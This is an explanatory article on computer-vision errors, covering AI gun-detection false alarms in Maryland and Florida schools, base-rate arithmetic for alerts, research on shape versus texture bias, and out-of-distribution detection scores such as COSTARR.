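The dispatch time comes from the complaint. The other times come from a joint statement by the county's schools and police, which appears in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*. The complaint alleges that at least six police cars came and that officers, many with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched all four students. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

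The county's reviewers had cancelled the alert within two minutes, a quarter of an hour before the police arrived. The principal had received the original alert for information only. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, relaying a report in Ars Technica, says Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal had missed the cancellation and had no training on the system. The inspector general recommended more frequent training and fewer recipients for each alert.

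Omnilert first said, in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, that the image closely resembled a gun and that the system had "operated as designed". After the lawsuit, the company apologized to the students in a statement reported in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. It said its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Under that policy, police should not have come, but Omnilert's own staff had also passed an image that county officials recognized as a crisp packet.

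The second case happened on 9 December 2025 at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) reconstructs it from the police report. Software from ZeroEyes, another security company, flagged a person in camouflage who seemed to be pointing a rifle down a hallway. ZeroEyes says trained employees review alerts before sending them, and this one went to the police. The school locked down, and an officer searched the classrooms without finding a gunman. Dispatchers then looked more closely at the image and told him the rifle might be a band instrument. He found a student with a clarinet in the band room, dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for a themed dress-up day.

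ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post, "We don't think we made an error." He said that the student had held the clarinet like a rifle and that it was better to send police than not to. The student told police he hadn't realized he was holding it that way.

Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union, also interviewed by The Washington Post, was less convinced that human review is enough. He argued that a reviewer who has just received a computer's gun alert and has only seconds to decide will tend to agree with it. The Florida case fits his account, since the dispatchers spotted the likely mistake in the same image that the company's reviewers had passed. But the three officials in Baltimore County overruled the computer, so reviewers don't always agree with it.

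In both cases the software may have responded partly to the person's pose. Developers usually train these systems on images such as photos of people holding guns, according to The Washington Post. If guns in those images usually appear with raised arms and gripping hands, features that respond to arms and hands will help the network during training. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* (2025) quotes the Florida police report, which describes the clarinet "in the position of a shouldered rifle". Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn't the Perfect Solution* (2025) reports that Allen, in the Maryland case, said he had been holding the packet with "two hands and one finger out".

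The explanations for the Maryland alert do not quite agree. EssentiallySports' *Did an AI Weapons Detection System at a Baltimore County High School* (2026) says the inspector general concluded that the software had interpreted a hand gesture as a threat. An Omnilert spokesman, quoted in Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*, blamed the lighting, the packet's colours and the way Allen held it. Investigators could help separate these causes by filming the same person in the same pose with empty hands, then filming the packet on a table in the same light. If the empty hands set off an alert, the packet was not needed to trigger it.

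### Seven false alarms a day

A news report of one mistake can't show how often such mistakes happen. It leaves out the hours of video in which the software made none, and amusing or frightening errors are more likely to be reported than dull ones. To measure the error rate, researchers have to run a detector on a known set of images and count its errors, as some have done with road scenes.

Simple arithmetic does show why even a very accurate gun detector might raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a school district has 250 cameras, and software examines one frame a second from each of them for eight hours a day. These figures are invented, as are the error rates below. The number of frames per day is

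250 × 8 × 3,600 = 7,200,000

If the software raises a false alarm on one frame in a million, it will raise about 7.2 false alarms a day. If a real gun appears once in 1,000 school days and the software never misses it, there will be 7,200 false alarms and one real one over that period. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 1 in 7,201, or about 0.014%. Even at a tenth of the false alarm rate, there would be 720 false alarms for each real one.

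Few image classifiers come close to one error in a million. An error rate of 5% would be an excellent FPR95 on many benchmarks, but here it would mean 360,000 false alarms a day.

Requiring the system to detect a gun in two consecutive frames would remove momentary glitches but leave most of the lookalikes. A student who holds a clarinet like a rifle probably does so for several seconds, and a crisp packet mistaken for a gun in one frame is likely to be mistaken for one in the next. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of two in a row would be one in a trillion, and the rule would eliminate almost all false alarms.

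Figures from Baltimore County suggest a similar pattern. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* says the lawsuit cites the inspector general's finding that more than 99% of the county's alerts were false. The students' lawyer told WMAR-2 News that there were 12 false positives a day. If each of the county's more than 7,000 cameras followed the invented schedule above, they would produce about 200 million frames a day, and 12 false alerts would be one per 17 million frames. The lawyer's figure comes from one side of a lawsuit and the schedule is a guess, but software can clearly classify nearly every frame correctly even when nearly all its alerts are false.

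If alerts typically carried a confidence like the 90% in the complaint, and fewer than 1% of alerts were real, that confidence could not have been the probability of a gun. A reviewer who read it as one would be far too ready to confirm the alert.

None of this makes the alerts useless. Both companies argue that missing a real gun is much worse than raising a false alarm. If it is L times as bad, an alert is worth raising when the probability p of a gun satisfies

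p × L > 1 − p

or p > 1 / (L + 1). Suppose a missed gun is 10,000 times as bad as wasting a minute of a reviewer's time. An alert is then worth sending to the reviewer if the chance of a gun is above about 0.01%, and the invented district's alerts, at 0.014%, just qualify.

Sending armed police should require stronger evidence than alerting a reviewer, because a needless police response can get someone hurt. If missing a gun is only 100 times as bad as a needless response, police should come only when the chance of a gun is above about 1%. The reviewer must judge which alerts meet this higher standard. Alaimo told The Washington Post that superintendents and police chiefs want an alert whenever there is "a fraction of a doubt", which is reasonable for alerting a reviewer but risky for dispatching police.

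Even a lower threshold would miss some guns. In January 2025, a student killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, although the school had gun-detection software, which CBS News identifies as Omnilert's. According to The Washington Post, the shooter was too far from the cameras for the system to detect his weapon. If the gun wasn't recognizable in the images, changing the threshold or having a careful reviewer check them couldn't have revealed it.

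Reviewers can also become less attentive. Over a 180-day school year, the invented district would send them about 1,300 false alarms and probably no real one. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, police would make about 13 needless visits a year. If they became stricter to avoid those visits, they might dismiss a real gun. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network warned of this kind of "alarm fatigue" in The Washington Post.

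## A cat's outline with an elephant's skin: shape against texture

The invented moon detector mistakes planets for the Moon because both look like round discs, but real networks may make little use of shape. An influential 2018 experiment suggested that the networks of the time recognized objects mainly by texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur or wrinkled skin. If that were generally true, a shared outline would explain few of their mistakes.

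### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and clock, and 48 pictures of textures, three per category. A texture could be a patch of elephant skin or many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the experiment classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 combinations, including a cat with an elephant's skin.

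People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions asked which object they saw and did not mention shape or texture. The networks classified the same images, and the researchers grouped the 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories.

The result is a single number:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture don't count toward shape bias. If a network labels 100 images of elephant-skinned cats as "cat" 20 times, "elephant" 60 times and something else 20 times, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%.

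People had a shape bias of 96%, while the networks ranged from 17% to 43%. All the networks were convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in an image. For the image of the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64% and split nearly all the rest between a lemur and a black swan.

ImageNet itself may explain much of this bias towards texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested a modified ResNet-50 that was limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, so it could not learn an outline. The right class was still among its top five predictions for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 93% for the normal network. Small patches therefore contain much of the information needed to separate the classes.

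### How later networks scored

Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture had not prevented the network from using shape. The network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 60%, compared with 76% after normal training, but training on both kinds of picture and then again on the ordinary ones removed this drop in accuracy.

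Shape bias rose more slowly in other networks. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes a 2021 retest of 52 networks in which even the most shape-biased relied on shape much less than people do. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) then reported a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B. A vision transformer like this one cuts an image into patches and lets each patch exchange information with all the others, so it can combine distant parts of an outline early on. Image generators adapted to work as classifiers scored higher still, and *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reported that three of them matched people.

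Training with language also helps. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with their captions, has a shape bias of about 60% in one common version. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture and often contain CLIP as a component. Most classified images by shape more often than by texture, and one model's shape bias ranged from 49% to 72% depending on how the question was worded. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may score differently.

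| Viewer | Shape bias | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| VGG-16 | 17% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| GoogLeNet | 31% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| AlexNet | 43% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, stylized training | 81% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ViT-22B | 87% | *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* |
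| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | about 60% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| Vision-language models, multiple choice | 53–74% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| Image generators as classifiers | 92–99% | *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* |

*A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) found that larger CLIP models were not always more shape-biased than smaller ones, so size alone does not explain the rise in shape bias. It also found that further training on ImageNet weakened the models' shape bias.

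### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original conclusion even for the older networks. They object that the "texture" in the 2018 images also includes colour and pieces of outline, and that it fills more of the picture because it covers the background as well as the object. They also suspect that the icons biased people towards shape, because each one was a silhouette.

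They instead weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut the picture into nine tiles and shuffled them to disrupt overall shape. Shuffling 36 tiles, each about 37 pixels wide, also broke up local shape, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly spares edges, and removed colour by converting the picture to grey. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names. The table gives the share of each viewer's original accuracy that remained.

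| Viewer | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when most of the texture was removed, but only 28% when small tiles of the image were rearranged. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Better training greatly reduced this dependence without changing the architecture.

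The 80% and 28% figures are harder to compare than they look because the two treatments differ in strength. By the paper's own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling 36 tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also adds square edges that no natural photograph contains. Some modern training methods alter images in similar-looking ways, which may have prepared the newer networks for the test.

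Comparing how people and networks respond to the same change in the images is safer. When the images were smoothed, people lost 2% of their accuracy and the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%, so this network did depend on texture more than people do. The experiment still gives good reason to doubt that texture was the network's main cue.

### Why the two tests can disagree

A forced choice between two conflicting cues shows which one wins, but testing whether the network can manage without a cue requires removing it. Suppose a network has two classes, cat and elephant, and gives each a logit of 2s + 3t, where s is 1 if the picture has that class's shape and t is 1 if it has that class's texture.

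| Picture | Cat logit | Elephant logit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 0 | Cat, 99% |
| Cat with elephant skin | 2 | 3 | Elephant, 73% |
| Cat with its texture removed | 2 | 0 | Cat, 88% |
| Cat with its shape removed | 3 | 0 | Cat, 95% |

This network would have a shape bias of 0% on the cue-conflict test, even though shape supplies two-fifths of an ordinary cat's logit. Raising the weight on shape from 2 to 2.9 would leave the score at 0%, but raising the weight to 3.1 would increase the score to 100%. In the removal test, removing either cue would not reduce accuracy, even though the network uses both, because each is enough without the other.

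There is evidence that real networks also retain information about the cue their answers don't follow. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that simple classifiers, trained on the internal activity of AlexNet and ResNet-50 as they processed cue-conflict images, could identify both the shape and the texture category, even though the networks' own answers favoured texture. The networks represented shape but gave it too little weight, as the moon detector did with mottling.

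The two tests also define shape and texture differently. The 2018 bottle texture contains whole bottles, outlines included, so a network that classifies the image as a bottle may have recognized a shape, even though the test counts that answer as reliance on texture. In the removal test, shuffling small tiles would break up these bottles, and the resulting drop in performance would count as reliance on local shape.

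In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) find further problems with the older test. Its score is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognizes either cue. A network that names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that names 80% and 20%. Many of the images are also hard to recognize. When networks could choose from all the ImageNet classes, on average they named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. Even people often disagreed about which texture an image showed.

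Kim and colleagues therefore made separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on these pictures, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the old images. But they chose categories with especially distinctive shapes or textures, and no picture put the two cues in conflict. The new score therefore reflects how well the network recognizes each cue alone, and doesn't show which it would rely on for an object that has both.

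Some researchers have already narrowed their claims. *The Shape of Events* (2026), which cites Burgert and colleagues, reports a more shape-biased network. It describes this result as a shift of preference and does not claim that the network relies less on texture.

### Backgrounds and other incidental cues

Style transfer changes the texture of the whole image, so the cat with elephant skin also has an elephant-skin background. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) turned the backgrounds of such images white and then gradually restored them. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the amount of background restored, and it also rose with the size of the object. Doubling an object's width and height doubles the length of its outline but quadruples its area, so a larger object has more texture relative to its outline. Part of the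 texture bias measured in 2018 therefore came from how much of each cue the images contained.

A background is an incidental cue because it accompanies an object without being part of it. The boat classifier that labels an empty lake "boat" relies on such a cue. Both kinds of test could reveal this reliance. Pasting a boat onto a street would make the object and background cues conflict, and blanking out the water would show whether the classifier can recognize a boat without it. The two results could differ for the same reasons as with shape and texture.

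The cues a network relies on depend heavily on its training images. Burgert and colleagues applied their method to ResNet-50s trained on everyday photographs, medical images, and satellite or aerial photographs. Disrupting shape reduced performance most on everyday photographs. Medical classifiers depended more on colour, except for one trained on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Networks trained on satellite or aerial photographs depended most on texture, perhaps because fields and housing look like repeating patterns from above. Colour in a tissue slide comes partly from the dye, which varies between laboratories, so a medical classifier's most useful cue may partly reflect the dye rather than the tissue.

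### Objects with the same outline or the same surface

These results suggest that different networks will mistake different lookalikes for familiar objects. This is an inference, because none of the experiments above counted how often a network assigned an unfamiliar object to a class it was trained on. A network that still recognizes a cat after its fur has been smoothed away can identify cats by shape, so it may also label a china cat as a cat. One that recognizes elephants from patches of skin may label a wrinkled grey boulder as an elephant. Being able to classify objects without a particular cue helps when a photograph is blurred, but it can also lead a network to misclassify objects that never had that cue.

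Both kinds of lookalike can fool the invented cat-and-elephant network, because either shape or texture alone can produce a confident "cat". Giving more weight to shape would make the network more like a person and less likely to be misled by fur, but also more confident that the china cat is a cat. Human-like use of shape therefore does not by itself prevent lookalike errors, and it may only replace texture errors with shape errors.

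The cue-conflict images give this some support, since a cat with elephant skin is an unfamiliar object. The ordinary ResNet-50 usually classified such images by texture, and the one trained on stylized pictures usually classified them by shape. But the images are artificial, so they give little evidence of how often real objects cause either error.

*Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (2021) adds support with its finding that increasing shape bias often led to more mistakes among fine-grained classes, such as dog breeds. Similar breeds can have nearly the same outline, and the difference between them may be in their coats. The 2018 test could not reveal this problem because its 16 categories were too broad. However, the mistakes were between classes the network had been taught, and the effect might be different for unfamiliar objects.

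In the closest test of the inference, training AlexNet on stylized pictures barely changed how near its outputs for animal-shaped objects were to its outputs for animals or ordinary objects. Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024), in *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, showed networks 33 animals, 33 ordinary objects and 33 objects made to look like animals, such as a cow-shaped cup. They measured the distance between the networks' output patterns, scaled so that the average pair of pictures was 1 apart. For an ordinary AlexNet, the animal-shaped objects were 1.18 from the animals and 0.77 from the ordinary objects. For an AlexNet trained on stylized pictures, the distances were 1.17 and 0.81.

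If a stronger shape bias led to more outline errors, the animal-shaped objects should have moved closer to the animals, but they hardly did. One possible reason is that a cow-shaped cup still has a rim and a handle, so its shape is only partly a cow's. Stylized training may also have strengthened the network's use of parts more than its use of whole outlines. The result counts against a simple link between shape bias and lookalike errors, but it measures distances, not labelling errors. A network can place these objects nearer to cups on average and still label some of them cows.

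CLIP placed the animal-shaped objects halfway between the two groups, at 1.02 from each. In what they describe as an informal check, Duyck and colleagues also tried a captioning program built on CLIP on nine of the pictures. It recognized four as objects in the form of an animal. It made a lookalike error on another, which it captioned "A large owl is sitting on a table".

CLIP's features may still capture much of the difference between an animal and its likeness. *Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference* (2025) collected about 700 pictures of lookalikes (including toys, sculptures and drawings) and 500 of real objects. It identified a direction in CLIP's features that runs from real objects to lookalikes across categories. Moving features along this direction shifted image searches and captions towards real objects or towards lookalikes.

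People also show this confusion, at least at first. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, recorded electrical brain activity while people looked at animal-shaped objects. The earliest responses closely resembled those to real animals. Activity that reflected what the objects actually were came later and was weaker.

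## New objects and ink marks: what detection scores respond to

A cow-shaped cup has a cow's outline, but it has a handle and no hide. An OOD score could mark the cup as unfamiliar because it lacks a hide or because it has a handle. According to Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, logit scores respond almost entirely to the absence of familiar features, just as Saturn's rings had no effect on the moon detector's output. If real networks work this way, an unfamiliar object will pass as familiar whenever it has enough familiar features, whatever else it has.

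### Missing features and added ones

A logit is a weighted sum of features, so a pattern can change it only if some feature responds to the pattern and has a nonzero weight. Suppose the logit for "cow" is 3 × outline + 2 × hide, with invented weights. A real cow, with both features at 1, has a logit of 5. The cup, with 0.8 for outline and 0 for hide, has a logit of 2.4. The missing hide accounts for 2 points of the difference and the imperfect outline for the other 0.6. The handle accounts for none of it. Painting a hide on the cup would raise its logit to 4.4, even with the handle still there.

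A real network may be more complicated than this. If it had also learned to recognize mugs, it might have a feature for handles with a negative weight for "cow", so adding a handle would lower the cow logit. Only measurement can show how much of a drop in the logit comes from missing patterns and how much from added ones.

Dietterich and Guyer measured this with PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs with hand-traced object outlines. They trained a network on eight classes, including bicycles, boats and dogs, and tested it on those and seven new ones, including motorbikes, buses and cats. To find out which features depended on the object and which on the background, they blurred only the object in each familiar picture. If a feature's value fell, they called it a presence feature, because it had been responding to something on the object. If its value rose, they called it an absence feature.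 Either kind can have a positive or negative weight for a given class, giving four combinations.

For each picture of a new object, they then worked out how far each feature had pulled the top logit below its usual level. The total fall is

Σⱼ wₖⱼ (f̄ₖⱼ − fⱼ)

where k is the class with the top logit, fⱼ is the value of feature j in the new picture, f̄ₖⱼ is its average over familiar pictures of class k, and wₖⱼ is its weight for that class. The table splits this sum for picture 838, which had the lowest top logit of the 857 new pictures.

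| Kind of feature | Weight | Effect on the logit when a familiar pattern is missing | Contribution to the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Positive | Lowers it | 6.23 |
| Absence | Negative | Lowers it | 1.11 |
| Presence | Negative | Raises it | 0.13 |
| Absence | Positive | Raises it | 0.05 |

The hypothesis concerns the first two rows, which account for nearly 98% of the fall. A handle with a negative weight for "cow" would belong in the third row, which accounts for less than 2%.

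Picture 838 is an extreme case, but presence features with positive weights also explained nearly all the variation among the other new pictures. For the new pictures with the highest logits, these features made a negative contribution to the fall, meaning that the objects activated them more strongly than an average member of the known class did. No threshold on the logit could reject such objects without also rejecting many genuine members of the class.

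Blurring an object leaves its outline in place, so a feature that responds only to the outline might hardly change, and Dietterich and Guyer would have missed its dependence on the object. An absence feature might also rise in response to a new pattern, in which case part of the 1.11 is a response to novelty. The network was not a good detector, with an AUROC of only 0.67, perhaps because several of the new classes resemble known ones, as cats resemble dogs and motorbikes resemble bicycles.

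New classes strongly activated fewer features in the CIFAR-10 network, which supports the same conclusion. In a two-dimensional map of that network's features, training had moved each known class away from the centre into its own cluster. The new classes mostly stayed near the centre, where few features are strongly active.

### Three predictions

Dietterich and Guyer drew three predictions from the hypothesis, and the tests already described support all three. First, the maximum logit should detect new objects better than the Mahalanobis distance, because a logit uses only the features that matter for its class. It did so in all five comparisons, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.88 against 0.45 to 0.63. Second, hiding part of a familiar object should make it seem new, and blurring had that effect. Third, training on extra classes should improve detection by giving the network more informative features,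 and adding eighty classes did improve it.

The third result would be just as likely if scores responded to new patterns, since extra classes would supply features for those too. *Empirical Evidences for the Effects of Feature Diversity in Open Set Recognition* (2025) also finds that more diverse features help to detect new classes, on small synthetic datasets, but it doesn't settle this question either. The Mahalanobis distance offers a better clue. It grows whether a feature is too low or too high, so its AUROC should have risen a lot with the extra classes if the new objects had begun to activate features of their own. The AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.59, while that of the maximum logit rose by 0.13, and the new objects still activated fewer features than the known ones.

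The hypothesis also implies that a new object will go undetected when it appears beside a familiar one. A dog next to an unknown kind of vehicle still produces a high dog logit, and the vehicle doesn't lower it. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects in a picture first and scoring each one separately, but this works only if the first step finds the unknown object.

### The familiarity trap

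A new object that shares nearly all the features of a known class should be the hardest to detect. In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) use the term "familiarity trap" for when a model confidently confuses a new class with a similar known one. They tested for it on photographs of living things, measuring similarity by the biological family tree. A new species was one step away if it shared a genus with a species in the training data, two if it shared only a family, and so on up to seven.

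One set of networks was trained on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species. All started from random weights, because a network pretrained on ImageNet might already have been trained on images of some of the "new" species. For new species one step away from the training species, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.68 for birds and 0.75 for insects. Detection was much better for distant relatives.

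The one exception was that plants and fungi, at seven steps, were harder to detect than animals at six. Lang and colleagues suggest that the networks had often seen plants behind the birds and insects during training, which could have made plants familiar. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the hypothesis well, because a leaf could activate familiar features without looking like a bird.

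The poor results for close relatives are weaker evidence for the hypothesis. Close relatives share the most familiar features, but they also have the fewest new ones, so a score that responded only to new features would also do worst on them. The experiment still shows that unfamiliar objects are harder to detect when they resemble familiar ones, whatever the cause. It may also miss some of the worst cases, because distantly related species can look alike. Many hoverflies look like wasps but belong to a different order of insects, which would put them four steps away.

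Lang and colleagues also tried to make networks less likely to mistake a new species for a familiar one by changing the training. If a network recognizes a species partly by features common to its whole genus, a new species in that genus will have those features too. They penalized features that helped tell genera, families and orders apart, so that the network would rely on features specific to each species. For comparison, they trained other networks to tell these larger groups apart as well as the species, which should strengthen the shared features.

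| AUROC for new species one step away | Birds | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.680 | 0.753 |
| Shared features discouraged | 0.699 | 0.766 |
| Shared features encouraged | 0.693 | 0.766 |

Discouraging the shared features helped slightly, but so did encouraging them. The gain is therefore poor evidence that shared features caused the problem. Discouraging them also made distant species harder to detect. Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, still describes new classes that closely resemble known ones as inherently hard to detect, and says most research has concentrated on easier cases.

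### Scores that look for something new

If logit scores don't respond to added patterns, another score could detect them directly. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, give the example of a system that treats rockets as normal and should reject everything else. It accepts some aeroplanes because the network's features for aeroplanes and rockets are close together.

Their remedy uses a network whose calculation for any one image reduces to a single set of weights on the input. These weights show which parts of the input the network used. The novelty score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the weights and the input, so it is high when much of the image played no part in the result. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers are in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated.) They combine this with an ordinary familiarity score. On a test that pairs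 each CIFAR-10 class with the most similar CIFAR-100 classes, the combination had an AUROC of 0.911, against 0.894 for the best earlier method. They also report up to 40% fewer missed anomalies on difficult benchmarks.

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) look for the missing information in the last layer of an ordinary classifier. They accept that logit scores respond to the absence of familiar features, and propose that this happens because of what they call attenuation. A feature that identifies one class is a distraction for many others, so training gives it a small weight in those classes' logits. For example, the handle feature that identifies a mug would add almost nothing to the cow logit, even when strongly active.

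Their score, also called COSTARR, uses the features both before and after the weights have shrunk them. It takes the list of features, and a second list in which each feature is multiplied by its weight for the predicted class. It joins the two lists and compares the result with the average joined list for that class:

score = ℓ × (1 + cosine similarity) / 2

Here ℓ is the top logit, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the cow classifier has a feature for handles, with a weight of zero. The painted cup's logit is 4.4 whether or not it has a handle, but adding the handle reduces its cosine similarity to a real cow from 0.99 to 0.95.

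Real networks can show a much larger difference. For one ImageNet class, Rabinowitz and colleagues compared 40 genuine pictures with the unfamiliar pictures that the network most confidently assigned to it. The average logits were close, at 8.96 and 8.14, but the average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37.

The overall gain depends on the network and the baseline method. The table gives accuracies on a mixture of familiar pictures and unfamiliar ones from NINCO, a collection chosen to contain no ImageNet classes. The researchers set the threshold beforehand on other pictures. PostMax, the best earlier method in most of their tests, divides the maximum logit by the overall size of the features.

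| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXtV2-H | Hiera-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.675 | 0.734 | 0.744 |
| Maximum logit | 0.641 | 0.732 | 0.723 |
| PostMax | 0.623 | 0.755 | 0.758 |
| COSTARR | 0.693 | 0.756 | 0.788 |

On ResNet-50, COSTARR beats PostMax by 0.070 but plain MSP by only 0.018. On ConvNeXtV2-H, a much newer network, it is level with PostMax. The improvement is consistent across the networks but modest.

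These results support the familiarity hypothesis as a description of logit scores, but the networks also held some information about what was new. A different calculation recovered part of it, as the Mahalanobis distance did for the mottling in the moon detector. However, COSTARR can use a new part, such as a handle, only if the network already has a feature for it.

Rabinowitz and colleagues also question how general the CIFAR-10 count is. PostMax works best when unfamiliar objects produce larger features overall than familiar ones, the reverse of what Dietterich and Guyer describe. Rabinowitz and colleagues find no consistent pattern in either direction across networks and classes.

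### Red ink and black ink

In the examples so far, unfamiliar objects were harder to detect when they were more similar to the training classes. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, report a case in which similarity in colour made ink marks easier to detect. They trained networks to label photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign, using 25,266 pictures without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested whether OOD scores would flag pictures that did contain ink or a chart. Red ink is closer than black to the reddish brown of the average lesion, and the AUROC for the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black.

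The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people count the passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many fail to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walk through the game. In later experiments, people were more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembled the things they were watching.

Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks, which included skin photographs, chest X-rays, metal nuts and pills. They labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the ink or chart in them. Some of the methods, like the Mahalanobis distance, measure how unusual the features are. Others, like MSP, depend mainly on the classifier's output or its last features. On the skin photographs, the AUROC was lower for colours unlike the lesion than for colours like it, by an average of 0.071 with the first kind of method and 0.015 with the second.

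| AUROC on skin photographs | Mahalanobis distance | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| Red ink | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Green, purple or black ink | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Red, orange or yellow charts | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Green, blue, black or grey charts | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Failing to detect the other inks would matter in practice because the classifier's accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower on pictures with purple ink than on clean ones, and 9 points lower on pictures with black ink.

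The large gap for ink is based on only 22 pictures with red ink alone, compared with 839 for black and 1,481 for purple. If the red marks happened to be larger, or to come from one clinic with an unusual camera, the score might have responded to that instead of the colour. Anthony and colleagues repeated the test with 25 trained networks, which shows that the result doesn't depend on one network, but all 25 were tested on the same 22 pictures.

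To isolate the effect of colour, they made colour-swapped copies of the pictures with charts. Turning red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.967 to 0.938, while giving the other charts the colour of a lesion raised it from 0.954 to 0.961. Colour therefore affects the detection of charts, but by far less than the gap of 0.13 for ink. They did not make colour-swapped copies of the pictures with ink.

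The X-ray experiment gives the clearest evidence that the training images determine which marks are easy to detect. The researchers trained networks to recognize enlarged hearts, which appear as bright areas, then added small squares of varying brightness to test images. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones, by an average of 6.3% in AUROC. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones, by 4.3%.

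The industrial pictures add less evidence because the metal-nut test has only eight pictures of each ink colour, and both inks are about equally far from the colour of the metal. The paper labels blue as the more similar ink in one place and black in another.

The size of the effect also depends on a method's settings, such as which of the network's layers many of the methods take features from. With some layers, the Mahalanobis distance detected red ink no better than purple or black. Anthony and colleagues picked the best setting separately for each kind of mark, but a hospital would have to choose one before knowing which marks would turn up.

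### Why a closer colour might stand out

Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect to how feature-based scores treat variation. They measured how much the training images varied along different directions in feature space, meaning combinations of features that rise and fall together. The images tended to vary more along the directions that better separated similar from dissimilar marks (rank correlation 0.47). The Mahalanobis distance divides by variation, so it counts a large shift along such a direction as a small one. In the moon example, overexposed training pictures hid the planets' lack of craters in the same way.

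A calculation with invented numbers shows what this explains. Suppose training images have a standard deviation of 4 along direction A, which mostly reflects colour, and 1 along direction B. Black ink shifts the features by 8 along A, and red ink shifts them by 2. If both also shift the features by 3 along B, the squared distances are

- black: (8/4)² + (3/1)² = 13
- red: (2/4)² + (3/1)² = 9.25

Dividing by the variation shrinks the difference between the inks, but black is still further away. For red to score higher, it must also shift the features more than black does along the directions in which they vary little. If black ink shifted the features by only 1 along B, its squared distance would be 4 + 1 = 5.

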